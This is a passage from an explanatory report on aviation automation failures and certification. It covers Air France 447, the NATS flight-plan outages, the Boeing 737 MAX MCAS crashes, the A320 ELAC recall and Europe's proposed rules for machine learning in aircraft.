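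Another explanation is the design of the cockpit. The stall warning relied on angle-of-attack readings, which the computers rejected as invalid when the measured airspeed was very low. The warning therefore stopped when the stall was at its worst and came back when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. A pilot who went by the warning could conclude that lowering the nose was causing the stall. The two side-sticks are also not linked, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. At one point the monitoring pilot took control and the other almost immediately took it back, and neither announced it.

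The stall warning had sounded correctly for 54 seconds before it first stopped, so its odd behaviour can't explain how the aircraft came to stall. Training better explains the first minute, and the warning's behaviour helps explain why three pilots failed to recognise the stall afterwards. BEA's 41 recommendations cover pilot training and cockpit design.

### What pilots forget

Since Bainbridge wrote about skill decay, researchers have looked for it in pilots. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew routine and non-routine flights, using the automation for some tasks and flying by hand for others, while the researchers introduced failures and graded the results. In the hardest condition, the pilots flew by hand without the flight director, a display that shows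 where to point the nose, and had to work from raw instrument readings.

The pilots were still reasonably good at scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015), an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, reports that they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that well-learned hand-eye skills, such as riding a bicycle, tend to last, while cognitive skills require a person to stop and think. The study suggests that pilots keep these cognitive skills better if they stay actively engaged while supervising the automation.

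A larger study, *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), was less reassuring about hand-flying. In it, 126 randomly selected airline pilots, both captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets, flew an approach by hand from raw readings. The study measured how far each pilot strayed from the radio beams that lead to the runway. The long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less accurately. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did.

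The two results can both be right, because a pilot can become less precise without failing a task. Casner's team counted a task as failed only when a pilot strayed from the speed, altitude or course by an operationally significant amount, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured finer differences. Neither study followed the same pilots over the years, so neither shows directly how fast a skill fades. Long-haul and short-haul pilots may also differ in ways other than practice. Pilots being tested in a simulator expect trouble, unlike the crew of flight 447.

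In response, the FAA has urged airlines since 2013 to let crews practise flying by hand when conditions allow, and it gave fuller guidance in a 2022 circular on managing the flight path. Casner's results suggest that this works only partly if pilots leave the flight director and map on, because they then practise moving the controls but not working out where the aircraft is and what to do next. Crews also get little chance to fly by hand at cruising altitude, where the reduced spacing between aircraft depends on automatic altitude control. They need a simulator to practise for a failure like the one on flight 447.

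### The UK failure of 28 August 2023

Airlines file a flight plan for every flight through controlled airspace, giving the route as a series of named waypoints. NATS, the company that runs air traffic control over the UK, uses a computer system to work out which part of each route crosses UK airspace and pass the details to controllers. On 28 August 2023, a bank holiday Monday, a single plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris stopped this system and its backup.

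*Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which the UK regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, commissioned from an independent panel, traced the failure to the way the NATS software handled one flight plan. The airline's plan was correct. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, added extra waypoints to it, as it normally does. The software found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace and then searched for the exit. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan. The next was Deauville in France, whose code, DVL, was in the original plan, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass hours before it reached the UK.

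The software had now found a flight that left UK airspace before entering it. It treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself to keep corrupt data from reaching the controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and did the same. About 20 seconds after the plan arrived, both systems were down.

Controllers still had stored flight data for the next four hours, but this data goes out of date as aircraft change speed, route or level. NATS estimated that its staff could keep it current by hand for only about two hours before they had to restrict traffic.

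Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the software typically handled 800 in a busy hour. At those rates, four hours would leave a backlog of nearly 3,000 plans, or about two days of typing. NATS therefore cut traffic to what its staff could handle. It limited flights to 360 an hour at 11:00, 60 at 12:20 and 30 at 13:00, and lifted the last restrictions at 18:03.

The CAA estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others. About 300,000 had flights cancelled, 95,000 had delays of more than three hours and another 300,000 had shorter delays, according to ITIJ's *New CAA interim report investigates air traffic control failure*. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, but found no reports of safety incidents caused directly by the failure.

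The repair took hours because the faulty plan stayed at the front of a queue. Each time engineers reconnected the system, it received the same plan and shut down again. The engineer who could do a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. NATS did not call the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, until more than four hours after the failure, and Frequentis estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes of being called.

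The pilots of flight 447 had less than a minute to understand the problem before the aircraft began to stall. They did not need more capacity, because one pilot can hold an airliner roughly level, and keeping the nose angle and thrust close to their cruise settings would probably have been enough until the speeds returned. The engineers at NATS also took a long time to understand the fault, but the company could keep aircraft on the ground meanwhile. Its limit was how fast people could type. NATS told the panel that it would need about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year, to reach 80 percent of the software's capacity by hand, and that they would make more errors. The panel agreed that this was not justified.

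### Why the backup did not help

The two NATS computers had separate power supplies and data feeds and stood in separate rooms, which protected against a broken part or a power cut. But both ran the same software on the same type of hardware, which left them open to a common-cause failure.

Suppose each computer breaks down by itself on one day in 1,000, and a plan that stops the shared software arrives on one day in 2,000. If h is the chance of an independent breakdown and s the chance of a shared fault, the chance of losing both computers on a given day is about

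P(both) ≈ h² + s = (1/1,000)² + 1/2,000 ≈ 0.0005.

Independent breakdowns would stop both computers about once in 2,700 years, but the shared fault would do it about once in five and a half years. A third identical computer would reduce the term for independent breakdowns from h² to h³ but would not change s, the term for the shared fault.

Running different software on the backup can reduce s, but only if the second program doesn't contain the same mistake. NATS had specified that the software must handle duplicate waypoints, but Frequentis missed the requirement while writing the code. A second team might well have implemented it correctly. NATS does use different software for some of its most critical systems, such as radar and radio. It told the panel that cost was the main obstacle to doing the same elsewhere, and neither company knew of another air traffic provider that did so for flight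 plans.

A cheaper option is to keep the backup from receiving any plan that has just stopped the main system. Frequentis agreed that, with hindsight, the designers should have done this. But setting a plan aside is risky, because later messages may amend it and make no sense without it. NATS also argued that stopping was the safest choice because the software could not determine whether one plan or many were faulty.

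NATS and Frequentis said that testing could not reasonably have found such a rare combination, and NATS pointed out that it had not occurred in the more than 15 million plans the system had processed. By the rule of three, 15 million plans without a failure show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below 3 in 15 million, or one in five million. NATS handles more than 2.5 million flights a year, so at one plan per flight, its record was compatible with a failure every two years.

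### The later failures

Within days, NATS had added filters to keep similar plans out of the system and written a new instruction for restarting it quickly, as Airport Technology reported. NATS (2023) said these changes would prevent any recurrence. The independent review made 34 recommendations, according to CAA (2025). One was for NATS to find ways to keep as much capacity as possible during a major failure without restricting flights. CAA (2026) declared that recommendation complete in June 2026 and closed the only other one still open.

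The same fault has not recurred, but there have been others. *Air traffic control glitch disrupts flights at Heathrow and other UK airports* (Tabahriti and Plucinska, 2026) reports that a radar-related problem disrupted flights for more than four hours in July 2025. On 8 September 2026, three months after the CAA closed the last recommendations, a different NATS system, the National Airspace System, failed. It is the core database that holds flight plans and matches them with radar tracks.

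The cause was an old, previously unknown software defect that could do harm only within a window of about a millisecond (Harding, 2026, *NATS report reveals one-millisecond software defect behind September air traffic chaos*). When a routine request for an aircraft's identification code coincided with a more urgent message, the flight data became corrupt. A built-in safeguard then cut the link between the database and the controllers' system at Swanwick in Hampshire, the centre that handles high-altitude flights over England and Wales.

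Controllers could still see aircraft on radar and speak to them, but they had to arrange handovers to neighbouring centres by hand, a task computers normally do. This took more of their time, so NATS again restricted traffic. It handled 6,094 flights that day instead of the expected 8,000 or so, according to NATS (2026). It also began testing a permanent fix.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NATS Air Traffic Control Failure Cost UK Economy £33m* cites a Cyber Monitoring Centre estimate that 450,000 passengers had their flights cancelled or delayed by more than two hours. That is fewer than the 700,000 affected in 2023, but the earlier figure includes people with shorter delays. About 395,000 people in 2023 had a cancellation or a delay of more than three hours, so the two failures may have seriously disrupted similar numbers of people. The 2023 software repair could not fix a defect in another system,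 but a manual fallback with more capacity would have helped on both days.

Less than two weeks later, on 21 September, a local network fault disrupted NATS's other main centre, at Prestwick in Scotland (CAPA, *UK CAA calls for airline, airport input on Sep-2026 technical incident*). The CAA has ordered another independent review, which will cover both September failures and is due to finish by 8 March 2027 (CAPA, *UK NATS publishes report on Prestwick centre technical issue in Sep-2026*).

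On 13 November 2026, network trouble made radio and radar feeds unstable at 17 of the 22 US air traffic control centres and stopped flights for four and a half hours. The FAA's contractor blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre, according to WPXI's *Routers' 'incompatibility' was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026). Sixty-eight devices of the same model as the failed one were already running. Mixing types of equipment can protect a network from a shared defect, but it also creates new connections that engineers have to test.

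## The Boeing 737 MAX and the assumed pilot response

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS kept acting on a false sensor reading. The pilots had to recognise this and switch the software off, whereas on Air France flight 447 the autopilot stopped and left the pilots to fly. MCAS followed fixed rules and worked as Boeing had designed it. Boeing had rated a false activation as a moderate hazard because it assumed that pilots would recognise and counter one within about four seconds.

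### Why Boeing added MCAS

The MAX is a version of the 737 with larger engines. Early in the design, Boeing found that the engines and their new housings pushed the nose up when the angle of attack was already high, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing made aerodynamic changes and added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter the effect.

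MCAS could act only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the angle of attack exceeded a threshold that varied with speed, the software brought the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Once the angle fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back. Pilots also trim the aircraft themselves, which means moving the stabiliser with switches on the control wheel so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column.

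At first, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, Boeing decided to extend it to low speeds to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall. The tail produces less force at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. Boeing's pilots assessed the hazards again in a simulator, and the company kept the same hazard rating.

The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS relied on one at a time and did not compare the two. If that sensor stuck at a high reading, the condition for activation remained met. A pilot could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with the trim switches, but this natural correction also reset MCAS, which would move the stabiliser again five seconds later. The limit on movement therefore applied to each activation and not to the total.

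### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. The captain's angle-of-attack sensor was reading about 20 degrees too high. A repair firm in Florida, Xtra Aerospace, had miscalibrated it, and Lion Air's maintenance staff had probably not tested it when they installed it, according to Malaysiakini's account of the Indonesian investigation. The FAA revoked the firm's repair certificate. Xtra settled with the agency but said it disagreed with the findings.

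As the nose lifted for take-off, the captain's stick shaker began rattling the control column to warn of a stall. The bad reading also made the captain's displayed speed and altitude lower than the first officer's, which set off two more alerts. All these alerts began before MCAS activated, and by then the first officer had already asked a controller for the aircraft's altitude and speed.

Once the flaps were fully retracted, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and five seconds later MCAS trimmed it down again. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from activating. After they retracted the flaps, it activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each activation, but only partly for the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.

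A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight and landed safely. After several activations, the captain noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself and used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. When he turned it back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. Their entry in the defect log was incomplete and nobody fixed the fault, according to the *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, the Indonesian investigators.

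Nine days after the accident, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual describing the symptoms of a false reading, with instructions for pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa with 157 people on board. The reading from its left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees higher than the reading from the right. The captain's stick shaker started, a general caution alert came on, and the displays showed different values.

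After the flaps came in, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. Three seconds later the captain began to trim it back up, but he undid only part of the movement. He countered a second activation in full, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and evidently used them, as the FAA had instructed. This stopped MCAS but left the aircraft nose-heavy, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. With the electric trim off, they could adjust the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand, which becomes very hard at high speed. The flight recorder shows two short electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, so somebody had probably turned the electric trim back on. Five seconds later MCAS activated a final time and pushed the nose down.

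### How four seconds became a safety argument

Before certification, a manufacturer lists the ways a system could fail and rates each one as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines how much proof the manufacturer must give. Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", meaning that it could add to the crew's workload or make the aircraft harder to control. On the usual scale, a major failure is allowed to occur at most once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one at most once in a billion.

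The assumption about pilots therefore reduced the required reliability by a factor of 10,000. It also meant that Boeing did not have to do the detailed failure analyses required for a hazardous or catastrophic rating. In those analyses, engineers trace the effects of each single fault, and they would almost certainly have found that MCAS depended on one sensor.

A short calculation shows how much the rating asked of pilots. Suppose false activations occur as often as a major rating allows, and pilots fail to cope with a fraction p of them. Then

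crashes per flight hour = (1/100,000) × p.

To keep crashes to one per billion flight hours, p must be no more than one in 10,000. At that rate, two crashes would take about two billion hours on average. The MAX had two within its first two years of service, when airlines were flying fewer than 400 of them, for a total of a few million hours at most. Sensors failing more often than the scale allows may explain part of the gap, but pilots clearly also failed far more often than one time in 10,000.

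Boeing tested the pilot response in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser at the speed and for the length of time that MCAS would. Pilots felt the column grow heavy and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the bad sensor reading behind the activation, so these pilots dealt with the stabiliser movement alone, without the stick shaker and disagreeing displays that the airline crews faced at the same time.

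The NTSB lists four of the assumptions Boeing used. They look weak against the three flights with the fault:

| Boeing's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise a false input and can override it with the normal controls | The earlier Lion Air crew noticed the automatic trim only after several activations |
| Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength | The Ethiopian crew had to keep pulling on the column even after using the cutout switches |
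| Pilots immediately trim away the extra force | They did trim, though not always at once or fully, and MCAS activated again five seconds later |
| Pilots follow the procedure they have memorised | None of the three crews used the cutout switches during the first activation |

The pilot's reaction time mattered because MCAS moved the stabiliser by about a quarter of a degree a second. A pilot who stopped it after four seconds would have about one degree to undo, while one who took ten seconds would have the full 2.5. Investigators for the US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. They found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the result.

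### Missing from the manuals

Pilots were also supposed to cope with a system they had never heard of. In 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual, and the agency agreed. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the extension of MCAS to low speeds.

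The technical case for not telling pilots about MCAS was that a false activation would look like a runaway stabiliser. Every 737 crew already had a procedure for that fault, so they didn't need to know the cause. But Boeing had concluded that pilots would recognise *continuous* nose-down movement as a runaway. MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts and paused when the pilots trimmed, so for a few seconds at a time, a crew could believe they had dealt with the problem.

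The FAA might have questioned this, but it lets qualified employees of a manufacturer approve much of the evidence on its behalf, and it had delegated much of the work on the MAX to Boeing. A panel of international regulators found in 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments that went to separate groups, which made the overall effect of MCAS hard to see. More direct oversight would probably have helped with the reliance on a single sensor, but it might not have changed the assumption about pilots, because FAA guidance allowed that assumption.

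### Boeing's defence and the replies

Boeing said that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure, according to Koenig and Krisher in *Safety board*. It also told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and the NTSB agreed that the assumptions were consistent with federal rules and guidance. The earlier Lion Air flight partly supports Boeing's view, since its crew found the cutout switches and landed. But they noticed the cause only after several activations, and the captain turned the system back on once before leaving it off.

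Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would", the Flight Safety Foundation reported. The NTSB said its 2019 report did not analyse the pilots' actions, which its accompanying statement left to the countries investigating the accidents. The agency argued that people will sometimes respond badly to a failure, so aircraft should be designed to limit the consequences when they do.

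The NTSB therefore made seven recommendations. It asked the FAA to require Boeing to reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that could accompany a failure, and to require other manufacturers to do the same for their airliners. It also asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators to the problem, develop tested methods for checking how pilots really respond, and write those methods into its rules. The last two recommendations were to set standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which action is most urgent, and to require their installation.

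Investigators still disagree about how much the Ethiopian crew contributed to the crash. Ethiopia's final report gives repeated MCAS commands based on a false reading as the probable cause, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. NTSB (2023) objected that the report paid too little attention to human performance. France's BEA (2023) agreed with the findings on MCAS but wanted an analysis of what the crew did between the sensor's failure and the first MCAS activation. These objections have some merit, because a crew that handles the first minute well has more time and less speed when the trim starts to move. But they do little to justify Boeing's assessment, which depended on nearly every crew performing well.

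### The redesign and the 2020 law

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020. Boeing says the revised MCAS turns on only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and is limited so that pilots can always override it with the control column. A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, so MCAS stays off, which is acceptable because pilots need it only in unusual conditions. The limit matters most for the old assumption about how pilots would respond, because a slow or confused pilot can now pull the nose up without first identifying the fault.

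Congress changed the certification process in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Under the act, safety assessments of significant design changes must use "realistic pilot response times". The FAA may no longer delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has reviewed the feature's underlying assumptions about human behaviour. Manufacturers must also tell the agency about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew.

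The act set goals for new rules but left the FAA to decide what counts as realistic. The agency revised its main rule on system safety assessments in August 2024. The revision deals largely with hidden faults that become dangerous when a second fault occurs, and it sets no response time for pilots.

Congress later softened the act's requirement on cockpit alerts. The act required airliners certified from the end of 2022 to have a modern alerting system, which the 737 lacks, but Congress exempted the two MAX models still awaiting certification. In return, it required Boeing to fit these models and existing MAX aircraft with an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. With these changes, a crew in the Lion Air pilots' position could at least stop the stick shaker.

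### The A320 recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command. The autopilot corrected this after four or five seconds, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from preliminary findings reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial database.

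The suspected cause was the elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, which control the surfaces that make the aircraft pitch and roll. The BEA says the nose probably dropped while control was switching from one ELAC to another. Four weeks after the flight, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. A high-energy particle can change a single bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or back.

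In *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), Airbus told airlines to replace version L104 of the ELAC software with the previous version before the next flight. It warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. The work took about three hours, and European and US regulators made it compulsory the same day. Around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, but by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the change, according to Airbus (2025). FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reports that the withdrawn software was itself a safety update, meant to protect against loss of control.

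After the Lion Air crash, the FAA left the MAX in service with the same software and relied on a revised procedure for pilots. An internal FAA analysis from December 2018, which a House committee later made public, estimated that without a software fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The estimate assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. Boeing was still working on a fix when the Ethiopian Airlines crash happened.

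The comparison is somewhat unfair to Boeing and the FAA, because Airbus had an earlier version ready to reinstall and Boeing had none for MCAS. But the type of failure also mattered. No pilot procedure can help if an elevator suddenly moves far enough to damage the aircraft, so the regulators could not rely on a human response to make the risk acceptable while they waited.

Investigators have not established what caused the JetBlue upset. The NTSB's preliminary findings, released on 29 January 2026, mention the ELAC software design only as a possible contributing factor, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. Most specialists suspect a cosmic ray from elsewhere rather than the solar particles Airbus first cited, because no burst of solar particles was in progress in late October, according to *Single event upset*, from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC.

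Radiation alone would not explain why one software version was vulnerable when earlier versions on the same computer were not. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, describes the usual protections. Several channels can make the same calculation and outvote one that is wrong, and the software can keep three copies of critical data so that it can repair a damaged copy. Daniels, who helped write the main standard for aviation software, suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not check and that had too little of this protection, but he says this is a guess.

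EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, still calls the computer's malfunction a possible contributing factor. It keeps the ban on L104 but lets airlines install later versions that Airbus has approved.

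## Europe's proposed rules for machine learning in aircraft

MCAS did what Boeing had specified, but the specification was dangerous. The usual way of assuring flight software could not have revealed this, because it only checks whether a program meets its requirements. Engineers cannot fully check even that for a trained neural network, because nobody writes down most of what the network should do. In November 2025 EASA proposed rules for such systems, but they have not yet become law.

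### How engineers assure conventional flight software

The standard for airborne software is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. An international committee wrote it, and both EASA and the FAA accept it. A project starts from written requirements, such as "warn the crew when the aircraft is more than 300 feet from its assigned level". Engineers break each one into smaller requirements, write code for these, and derive tests from the requirements rather than from the code. They also record which code and tests belong to each requirement. These records should expose any requirement that has no code and any code that no requirement calls for. The supplier of the NATS flight-planning system missed a written requirement on duplicate waypoints, which is the first kind of error.

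The engineers then measure how much of the code the tests have run. The required thoroughness depends on the worst effect a failure could have.

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every condition, showing that it can change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | Every decision, with each possible result |
| C | Major | Every statement |
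| D | Minor | The main requirements, with no measure of code coverage |

MCAS's command to lower the nose depended on three conditions. Level C would require one test in which all three hold, so that the command runs. Level B would add a test in which the command does not run. Level A would require four tests, one with all the conditions true and three with a different condition false each time, to show that each condition matters. The standard has 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D, but it does not require an estimate of how often the software will fail.

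### Why the method fails for a trained network

Engineers can require a camera system to find a runway, but they can't break that requirement down into rules about pixels. A grey image of one million pixels, each with 256 possible shades, can take 256^1,000,000 forms, a number with about 2.4 million digits. Nobody can describe in words which of those images show a runway. Instead, people mark the runway in thousands of sample images, and a training program adjusts a neural network's numerical weights until its answers match the marks. The choice of images therefore defines much of what the network is required to do.

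Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that neural networks severely weaken the standard checks. No single weight corresponds to a requirement, so engineers can't trace one to the other. Code coverage also loses its value, because a network runs much the same multiplications and additions on every image. One test image can produce 100 percent coverage whether or not the network finds the runway. Engineers also train the network on powerful computers, and the smaller computer on the aircraft may calculate slightly different answers.

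A fixed network should give the same answer whenever it receives the same image, but it is hard to know what it will do with an image unlike those in the tests. Engineers can still use DO-178C to show that the code running the network multiplies and adds correctly, but this gives no evidence that the weights are right.

### What the proposal covers

EASA's proposal, NPA 2025-07, would create a general framework for AI in aviation, with requirements on assurance, human factors and ethics. It classifies AI systems by how they divide work with people. The descriptions below follow EASA's, and the examples apply them to the runway camera.

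| AI level | Division of work | Example | In the proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, assistance | The system informs or advises, and a person decides | Outlines the runway on a display | Yes |
| 2, human-AI teaming | The system decides or acts under a person's oversight | Steers towards the runway while a pilot watches | Yes |
| 3, advanced automation | The system acts with little or no human intervention at the time | Lands an aircraft that has no pilot on board | No |

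These numbers describe the system's authority, while the letters in DO-178C describe how bad a failure could be. A system that only gives advice can still be dangerous if pilots rely on it.

The proposal stops at Level 2 partly because EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* bases the work on a March 2024 concept paper that covered only Levels 1 and 2. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that regulators wanted to prove the fundamentals on systems with a person involved before moving on. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance on Level 3, for operations in which the person may be far away or absent, and took comments until August. The draft also covers reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

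NPA 2025-07 sets out the assurance EASA expects for supervised and unsupervised learning, according to staff of the flight-training company CAE quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. In supervised learning people supply the right answers, such as marked runways, and in unsupervised learning a program looks for patterns in unmarked data. EASA told Halldale that it would at first limit how critical an AI system may be, and that no safety-related system may keep learning in service. The limit on criticality may be similar to that in EASA's earlier guidance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially refuse learned components at software Levels A and B, so a failure could have at most a "major" effect. Makers also can't claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

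### Finding a runway, step by step

EASA calls the extra work learning assurance. It is meant to show that engineers have found and corrected errors in the data and the training, and that the network performs well enough on cases it was not trained on. EASA's concept paper includes a visual landing system from a joint project with the company Daedalean. The simplified example here uses invented figures. A camera looks ahead during the approach, a network marks the corners of the runway, and a display shows the outline to the pilot, so the system is classed as Level 1.

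The engineers first define the operating domain. They might choose daylight, visibility of at least three nautical miles, paved runways at least 100 feet wide, and approaches from three miles out down to a height of 200 feet. Snow and darkness are outside the domain. They also state how accurate the outline must be at each distance.

The images must represent that domain, including combinations of its conditions. Five kinds of light, four of weather, six of runway surface and ten distance bands make 1,200 combinations, so 50 images of each would total 60,000. If all the wet runways are at one airport, the network may learn features of that airport instead of features of wet runways. The runway marks on the images also need checking. If an image is 1,000 pixels wide and covers 50 degrees, one pixel at three nautical miles is about 16 feet across. A runway 150 feet wide then takes up only nine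 pixels, and a person who misplaces a mark by two pixels introduces an error of about 32 feet.

Before training, the engineers set aside images for testing. They should split the training and test images by airport rather than at random, because two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same, and testing a network on one after training it on the other shows little about how it handles new images. During training they record the data, settings and software so that an investigator can later reconstruct how this version of the network was produced, and after training they freeze its weights.

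The next step is generalisation, how well the network does on new images. EASA's guidance asks for a number. One standard bound, for n independent test images with a measured error rate ê, is

true error rate ≤ ê + √(ln 20 / 2n), with 95 percent confidence.

With 10,000 images and a measured error rate of 1 percent, the true rate could be as high as 2.2 percent. This bound assumes that the images are independent. At ten images a second, however, a two-minute approach yields 1,200 images, so 10,000 could come from fewer than nine approaches, all in similar light. Counting approaches instead of images is safer. By the rule of three, showing a serious error rate below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 approaches without such an error. If each flight lasts an hour and ends in one approach, showing that the network alone meets the one-in-100,000 limit for a major failure would take 300,000 approaches.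 Designers will therefore probably want a conventional cross-check, such as comparison with the aircraft's satellite position.

To test robustness, engineers add glare, lens dirt or slight blur to the images and measure how far the outline moves. Mathematical proofs like those for the collision-avoidance networks are much harder here because the input is a million pixels instead of a handful of numbers. The system also needs a monitor that removes the outline when conditions fall outside the operating domain, since losing the outline is only a nuisance, while an outline placed on a taxiway could kill people. Bainbridge's advice that automation should make its failures obvious also applies here.

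Finally, the engineers move the network to the aircraft's computer, often with less precise weights, and test it again there. EASA draws the process as a W. The usual V runs from requirements down to code and back up through testing, and EASA adds a second V for the data and training. Once the system is in service, the operator records its performance and watches for signs of decline, such as errors at airports with new markings. The maker may retrain the network on the ground but must treat the result as a controlled change. US rules for medical devices, by contrast, let makers have some planned updates approved in advance.

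These steps can give good evidence about performance inside the operating domain, but much less about whether the engineers described the domain correctly. If nobody thought of a freshly painted taxiway beside a worn runway, the training data and tests may not include such an image, and the network can still pass every step. Boeing's analysis of MCAS had a similar gap, because its simulator tests left out the alerts that came with a false sensor reading.

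### Comments and a late standard

The public could comment on NPA 2025-07 until March 2026. EASA had still not published its responses in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the "sole decision-making authority", and warned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority where safety is at stake. It also considers systems unsuitable if nobody can follow how they reach a decision. Taken literally, this position would rule out Level 2, in which the system may act by itself under oversight. But pilots already let autopilots act, and they have to follow TCAS instructions. The association has a stronger case if it objects specifically to learned components, because reviewers can't read a network's weights the way they can read an autopilot's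 rules.

A second proposal is meant to connect the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA planned to issue it in 2026, according to Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, but had not done so by September. It will be a large job because the terms of reference list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks, from airworthiness to ground handling.

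The proposal sets objectives, and the ED-324 standard is meant to give companies an accepted way to meet them. EUROCAE, which develops aviation standards in Europe, is writing it with its American counterpart SAE, which calls it ARP6983. Slides in SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) list about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot and a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) moved the target to the third quarter, and EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

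The first edition will be narrower than EASA's proposal. It covers only supervised learning that is complete before the system enters service, and only for software up to Level C. It leaves out human factors and information security, which are covered in separate reports, also in draft. The committee has not agreed on any guidance for Levels A and B, so neither the law nor the industry yet has a settled way to approve a network whose failure could directly cause a crash.

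### The American approach

The FAA has started with individual projects. In its 2024 roadmap on AI safety, it tells applicants to use existing certification methods except where these clearly fall short, and to begin with non-critical functions. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes during use, and only learned AI is likely to be approved early.

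Collins Aerospace provided a test case with a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaces a conventional calculation that needs much more computing power. Collins chose this function because a failure would matter little (it is at software Level D). The company gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating domain, the training data and process, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and recorded this in an "issue paper", the FAA's tool for unusual cases. This account comes from Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins. The case shows that a company can take a neural network through the American system, but altitude advice that pilots can ignore is about the easiest kind of function to start with.

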